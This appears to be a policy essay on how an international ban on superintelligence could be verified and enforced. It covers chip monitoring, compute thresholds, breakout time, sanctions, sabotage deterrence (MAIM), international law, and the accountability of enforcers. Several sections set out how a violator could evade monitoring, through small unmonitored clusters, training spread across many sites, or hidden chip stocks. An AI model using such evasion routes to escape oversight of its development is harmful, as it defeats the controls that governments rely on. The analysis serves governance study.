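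More recent work tries to make monitoring simpler. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, instead of attaching a device to every chip. Inspectors would still have to analyse the recordings for evidence of how the operator used the cluster. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a way to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This would reveal that a chip had moved from Texas to Shanghai, but not what it was computing.

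| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Established | Intrusive, and inspectors must know the site |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Depends on insiders who are willing to talk |
| Satellites and intelligence agencies | In use | Small sites look ordinary |
| Location checks by signal delay | New | Does not reveal what a chip is computing |
| Security features inside chips | Partly available | A major state might defeat them |
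| Data intercepts and power sensors | Need development and testing | An operator may be able to imitate permitted work |
| Neutral data centre | Not yet built | Both sides must trust the building and its equipment |

Inspectors could verify a strict ban sooner than a milder rule. They can confirm with existing methods that a known cluster is switched off, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. Verifying Amodei's speed limit would require much more, because inspectors would have to know which model had helped with which piece of research.

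MIRI's draft also depends on telling training apart from the ordinary use of finished models. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange much more data during training than during ordinary use, so slower cables between them would have prevented large training runs while permitting ordinary use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could assume that ordinary use did little to advance superintelligence. That assumption is much weaker now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code. Inspectors would also have to check what the models were working on, and Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult that would be.

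### What 16 chips can do

Sixteen H100s at half speed perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would begin, in about two weeks, so an owner who obeyed the size limit could easily break the reporting rule. Training a forbidden model from scratch would take much longer, because the chips would need about four years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. In one year they would perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, about 1/2,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

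The limit on further training of existing models is easier to break. Sixteen H100s can reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in less than five months, or in half that time with 8-bit numbers. Someone could download an open-weight model and train it past the legal limit on chips that nobody was required to monitor. Scher and colleagues accept that the size limit for unmonitored clusters might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. That would only double the training time, and inspectors would have to find more and smaller groups of chips.

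### How algorithmic progress erodes the threshold

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of three each year, a one-year training run on 16 H100s could match Grok 4 in about seven years, since the gap in compute is 2,000-fold and 3⁷ is 2,187. The table gives the number of years for each group of H100s.

| H100s | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year | 60 times a year |
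|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Grok 4 is only a convenient reference point, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. Developers have since released much stronger models, and none is known to be a superintelligence. If a dangerous system took 100 times as much compute as Grok 4, the wait for 16 chips would rise to about 11 years at the slowest rate and three at the fastest.

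The estimates of progress differ partly because researchers measure different things. Scher and colleagues take their factor of three from a 2024 study of how well models predicted the next word in standard texts. Analysts who compare scores on broad tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding have found faster progress, because those scores also reflect better data and improvements made after a model's main training. Some of the gain may be spurious, since developers can train a model on questions like those in the tests. Few companies publish how much compute they use, so the calculations also rest on a small number of uncertain figures.

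The highest rates of efficiency improvement usually describe how fast followers catch up with a leader. A small model that learns from a large model's answers looks very efficient if analysts leave out the compute used to train the large one. Learning from a larger model's answers helps a violator match an existing model, but not surpass the best. Many improvements also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so an owner of 16 chips might gain less than average.

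By November 2026, 16 months after Grok 4's release, training an equally capable model would take about 10²⁶ FLOP if the compute required fell by a factor of three a year, the low extreme, but only about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it fell by a factor of 60, the high extreme. At the higher rate, a hidden group of 1,000 H100s could train such a model in under seven weeks.

All these calculations assume that research continues at its recent pace. But laboratories made past improvements with thousands of employees and experiments on very large clusters, which MIRI's draft would stop. If progress slowed to a factor of 1.3 a year, 16 chips would need about 29 years instead of seven to match Grok 4. Scher and colleagues include research restrictions for this reason. They expect that home computers would eventually become dangerous without these restrictions, and they think monitoring home computers would be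 wrong even if it worked.

AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink over time if nobody could add to it. If half the chips failed every three years, the stock would lose about a fifth of its capacity a year. But a threefold improvement in algorithms would more than make up for a year's loss, so chip failures would protect a ban only if the research restrictions also worked.

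### Work spread over many places

A violator could also divide a training run among sites that each stay below the size limit. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million, which many governments and companies could afford. If splitting the work did not slow it down, the sites would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, 25 times MIRI's limit on a training run.

Training one model across several sites is slower, because the chips normally exchange large amounts of data and internet links are far slower than the cables in a data centre. Researchers have found ways to make the chips communicate less often. MIRI's draft would ban further work on these methods and treat the linked sites as a single illegal group. Each site would look legal by itself, so inspectors enforcing that rule would have to notice the pattern of chip purchases or network traffic.

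Other methods may need little compute from the start. Today's AI systems learn from far more data than a person does, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI, and that the proposed agreement would not hold if such an approach succeeded. Records of chip sales and electricity use would not reveal these researchers.

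### Checking limits on research

Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. They count about 2,700 people credited on recent models at six companies, and put the total at leading companies at around 5,000. Probably only hundreds are essential. In the wider field, about 70,000 people attend the main conferences and many millions know the basics.

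Their draft would have each country set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and tell them which topics are off limits. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work and track where they now work. Auditors could work inside organisations whose projects closely resemble forbidden ones. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their knowledge.

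Developers would also have to show inspectors the code for any training run using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The code could contain only techniques on an approved list, so a new method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. But a laboratory hiding its discoveries would have no reason to submit them, so this check would mainly catch careless or unwitting violators.

Insiders would be the best source of information about a deliberate effort to break the ban. The draft would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Several hundred people would find it hard to keep such an effort secret for years if the public thought it could kill everyone. But thousands of Soviet scientists worked on biological weapons for well over a decade before the first major defection, in a country that punished disclosure severely. Baker and colleagues say the value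 of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

Counting researchers also becomes less useful as AI does more of the research, as Claude has begun to do at Anthropic. A secret project running similar models on hidden chips would need fewer people, so fewer could defect.

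## What enforcement would require and whom it would empower

Evidence that somebody is building a forbidden AI system is useful only if governments can stop the project before it succeeds, because a later penalty can punish the violator but not prevent the system. How long governments have depends on the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability after starting to cheat. Some of that time passes before inspectors notice anything, and more passes while governments check the evidence and argue about a response.

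### How breakout time limits the response

Suppose a government expels the inspectors from its data centres and starts a forbidden training run. The table shows how long the run would take to match the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4, if each H100 ran at half its maximum speed.

| H100s | Time to match Grok 4's training compute | Responses that could take effect in time |
|---|---|---|
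| 10,000 | 3.2 years | Sanctions, export controls, sabotage, armed attack |
| 100,000 | 116 days | Sabotage or armed attack, or sanctions if the violator gives in quickly |
| 1 million | 12 days | Only sabotage or an armed attack prepared in advance |

If training a dangerous system took 100 times as much compute as Grok 4, it would take more than three years even on a million chips. Nobody knows how much compute would actually be required, so governments would have to choose a response without knowing how much time they had.

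Under MIRI's draft agreement, a government that faces a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation fails and the executive council immediately orders an inspection, the government has another 24 hours to let inspectors in. The procedure would take about a week of the 12 days.

Scher and colleagues accept that breakout may be too quick if AI chips are allowed to exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and they hope that good monitoring and a firm will to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter warning.

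### Prosecution, sanctions and export controls

A government can act fastest against a violator on its own territory, where police can enter the building and a power company can cut off the electricity the same day. MIRI's draft would oblige each country to set penalties severe enough to deter forbidden research. It cites the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggests that states might even treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Researchers who made a forbidden discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel.

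Most researchers want legal, paid work, so the threat of losing funding and the chance to publish might deter them. Prison is a weaker threat to someone who expects a superintelligence to put its owner beyond the reach of any court, and no threat if the violator's own government is paying for the project.

Other countries must then apply pressure. The draft's executive council could demand more monitoring, require a country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Except in emergencies, states would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force.

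Sanctions work slowly and sometimes fail. The Security Council imposed them on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, nine years after the Council first sanctioned it. Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines are more useful against a fast project because they take effect before anyone cheats. A country with 10,000 chips instead of a million has a breakout time a hundred times as long.

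### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The paper calls this scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities, giving the rival a chance to back down at each step. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on a state disabling a project before its owner can use the result.

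A threat of sabotage deters a rival state only if it makes the project not worth attempting. Suppose the project costs 5, success is worth 100, and sabotage stops it with probability *q*. The state's expected gain from going ahead is 100(1 − *q*) − 5, which is positive unless *q* is at least 95%. If the saboteur would also destroy other assets worth 50 whenever it stopped the project, the state would give up once *q* passed about 63%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a saboteur who cannot be nearly certain of success has to threaten something beyond the project itself.

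One of the main criticisms in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, is that sabotage would only delay an AI project, because developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model and switch off threatened machines before an attack spreads. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing. If sabotage can't convince a rival that its project will fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial, states would also have to threaten to make the rival regret succeeding, which they call deterrence by punishment. Punishment is usually the less stable form of deterrence, and relying on it would increase the danger of war.

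Abecassis also doubts that states could agree on a line that would trigger an attack if crossed. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. By the time a rival crossed that line, it might be too late to respond, or the rival might approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work, for example, grew in 2026 without any single event that a foreign government could have called a violation. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that threats would force rivals to accept inspections, but a state would have to make those threats before it could see whether anyone had crossed the line.

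Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it has little reason to stop. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, criticises the scheme partly because the United States and China are only months apart in AI development, which makes it doubtful that either could gain a decisive lead.

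Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that fully automated research would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence, and that it could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They think vague threats can deter, since American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response and nobody has taken down the US power grid. They add that even a rival that refused to stop would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions. They argue that states exposed to one another's sabotage would, over time, prefer a treaty with inspections.

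Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with the power grid is weak, because a blackout is visible and the automation of research is gradual. Their argument that states may sabotage one another anyway is stronger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a standoff of mutual sabotage as a possible default, stable only if each side can observe and damage the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to early or mistaken attacks, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war.

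Better security could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies protected their projects well enough to defeat covert sabotage, states would have only missile strikes left to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja would therefore discourage protection that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But the defences that keep out a foreign agency also stop criminals from stealing a model, so a government would be asking companies to stay vulnerable to foreign sabotage while still keeping criminals out.

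### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then started a larger secret effort to enrich uranium. Historians disagree about how much the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with wide access found the secret programme and dismantled it.

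Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds. By the estimate Abecassis uses, it affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later, partly to disable the underground plant at Fordow. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back one to two years. Inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. More bombing followed in 2026, and Iran still keeps inspectors out of the damaged sites.

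In these cases force caused delays, and in Iran it also left inspectors knowing much less. A strike on a data centre might cause a shorter delay. Large data centres are easier to hit than a plant inside a mountain, but their owners can keep copies of the models and code elsewhere. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a strike would cause a delay of years only if the victim could not buy new chips. Destroying a leading chip factory would cause a longer delay, but it would also deprive the rest of the world of chips for phones, cars and hospitals.

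### What international law permits

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. MIRI's draft turns this idea into an article on "Protective Actions". Any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb it, but only as a last resort and only as far as necessary. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression, and the executive council would review it.

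The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51, which the draft invokes, protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers think a state may also strike first when an attack is about to begin, but far fewer think it may strike to prevent a danger that might appear months later. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor.

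A treaty could not easily remove this obstacle. It would not bind countries that refused to join, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. If a member broke the agreement, the others could lawfully suspend some of their own obligations to it, for example on trade, but this right does not include the use of force.

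Hendrycks and Khoja think that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, and that norms will change once officials understand the danger. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Current law is closer to their view, although states have often used covert sabotage anyway.

Even a lawful attack would have to obey the law of war. Castel and Castel set out its rules in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* when discussing the control of autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may also run software for banks and hospitals, which would make both judgements difficult.

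The two Canadian lawyers do not expect a ban, because they think powerful states would refuse to give up the economic advantage and inspectors would struggle to enforce a convention. They would instead make superintelligence part of the "common heritage of mankind", the status that the law of the sea gives to the deep seabed. No country could claim it, and an international authority would license developers and supervise their work. States might accept this more readily than a ban because it offers them a share of the benefits. Licensing would reduce the incentive to cheat, but the authority would still need a way to stop anyone who built superintelligence without a licence.

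### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn mostly useful balls and some that do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As an example, he imagines that physicists had found a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from a few common materials. Some of the world's billions of people would have used it.

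He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve their worst common problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy the world. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

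If a black ball let individuals cause such harm, police would have to stop every attempt in advance. Bostrom illustrates this with a device that everyone wears around the neck. AI would check recordings from its cameras and microphones for suspicious activity, and human officers would review the alarms. If a technology instead tempted states to strike first, the remedy would be a global authority able to restrain them. Bostrom does not recommend building either now, and he warns that both could help create a lasting tyranny. His claim is conditional, since nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball.

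Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would not yet require anyone to wear a camera, because only large organisations can train frontier models. But unless research restrictions slowed it, algorithmic progress would gradually let smaller companies, and then people at home, train equally capable models, and enforcers would have to monitor more people every year.

Critics object that such powers would outlast their purpose. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, and his successors kept it in force for over four decades after the hostages came home. An agency that prevents superintelligence would be even harder to abolish, because its officials could present every year without a disaster as proof of their success. Citizens could test that claim only by taking the risk the agency was supposed to prevent.

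### Kurzweil's warning and MIRI's reply

Kurzweil warned that only a totalitarian system could enforce a ban on a broad field of technology. Whether his warning applies depends on what officials would have to monitor. Nuclear inspectors visit factories in many democracies without making those countries less free, and monitoring a few thousand data centres would be a similar task. MIRI's proposed research restrictions go further and would allow officials to interview scientists, track where they work and punish them for publishing a method.

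Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but think uncontrolled development is more dangerous to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They add that many of the tools for enforcement already exist, since the United States conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and restricts nuclear research.

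Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its builders could control it. If it is decades away, citizens would bear the burden of enforcement for years before it prevented anything. A ban would also leave today's models available, and a government could still use them to track opponents or automate its police. That government would then have the surveillance Kurzweil feared and some of the concentrated power the ban was meant to prevent.

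The danger also depends on who makes the decisions. MIRI researchers have published another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has many of the same rules but divides power differently.

| Decision | Scher and colleagues' draft | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the executive council | United States and China at first | Five permanent and ten elected members |
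| Ordering a challenge inspection | Consensus of the council | Majority of the council |
| Amending the agreement | Consensus of the council | No member country objects |
| Reviewing a member's use of force | The council | The council, which reports to all members |

A council of only America and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries, could act quickly, and they may accept nothing else. But it could also change the rules for other countries without their consent, and neither government would be likely to find itself guilty. A council of 15 could order an inspection in either country against its wishes, which makes it fairer but also makes both countries less likely to join.

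### How a ban would end

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examined treaties on weapons and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None specifies when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. They mostly regulate what happens when one country wants to leave early.

He judges possible exit conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much freedom they leave to each state, and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Companies could also prepare during the wait and start a large project the day the limits ended. Requiring progress in safety research would track the danger better, but someone would have to decide how much progress was enough. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that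 include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and an established expert consensus.

Tests might help the experts decide, but a system that passes them can give false confidence. In one trial that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

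Certifiers would also face pressure from both sides. Companies that expected to profit from new models would try to meet the wording of any condition for ending the ban, even if they didn't meet its purpose. Others would gain from keeping the ban. Developers that already sold powerful models would have no new competitors, officials would keep their jobs, and a country behind in AI would benefit from the halt to its rivals' progress. Finke warns that if the ban were to end after a period without AI accidents, someone could cause accidents to prolong it. If it could end only once particular countries had joined a global AI project, any of those countries could keep the ban in place by refusing to join.

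Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the record time for building a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one.

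MIRI's draft agreement has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. Before leaving, a country would have to give up its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Other states could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. If members deadlock, the side that prefers the default outcome can wait. That favors those who want to resume development if the agreement expires unless renewed, and those who want to keep the ban if it continues until repealed, even if the danger has passed.

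### Keeping the enforcers accountable

A ban can leave a country's constitution in force and strengthen its government's control while weakening its citizens' power to change policy. Under MIRI's draft, voters in Brazil or Canada could elect a party that opposed the agreement. But that party could not revive the country's AI industry by withdrawing, and it would have no vote on the council while the United States and China were the only members. The restriction is deliberate, because a ban that any electorate could abandon would not stop a determined country. A ban strong enough to prevent a singularity could therefore fail the accountability test even if it worked as intended.

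Some designs would reduce this danger. Governments could focus inspections on chip factories and large data centres, where they intrude on few people, and require a judge's permission before inspectors search a home or question a scientist. The agency that looks for violations could be barred from deciding guilt or certifying when AI is safe. Legislators could vote on whether to renew the powers every few years after an independent public review, although they often renew expiring laws with little thought. Whistleblower protection could cover people who report abuses by inspectors as well as those who report hidden chips. Enforcement agencies could accept limits on their own AI, perhaps by using AI agents designed to follow treaties, if developers can make them reliable.

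Most of these safeguards are slow, so they depend on a long breakout time. If a violator needed several years to build a forbidden system, a court could examine the evidence, legislators could debate sanctions, and a wide council could vote before anyone used force. Limiting the number of chips in the world, or starting the controls before algorithms improve much further, would help lengthen the breakout time. If breakout took 12 days, a president or a general would probably have to decide whether to attack based on secret intelligence, and the public would learn the reasons afterwards.
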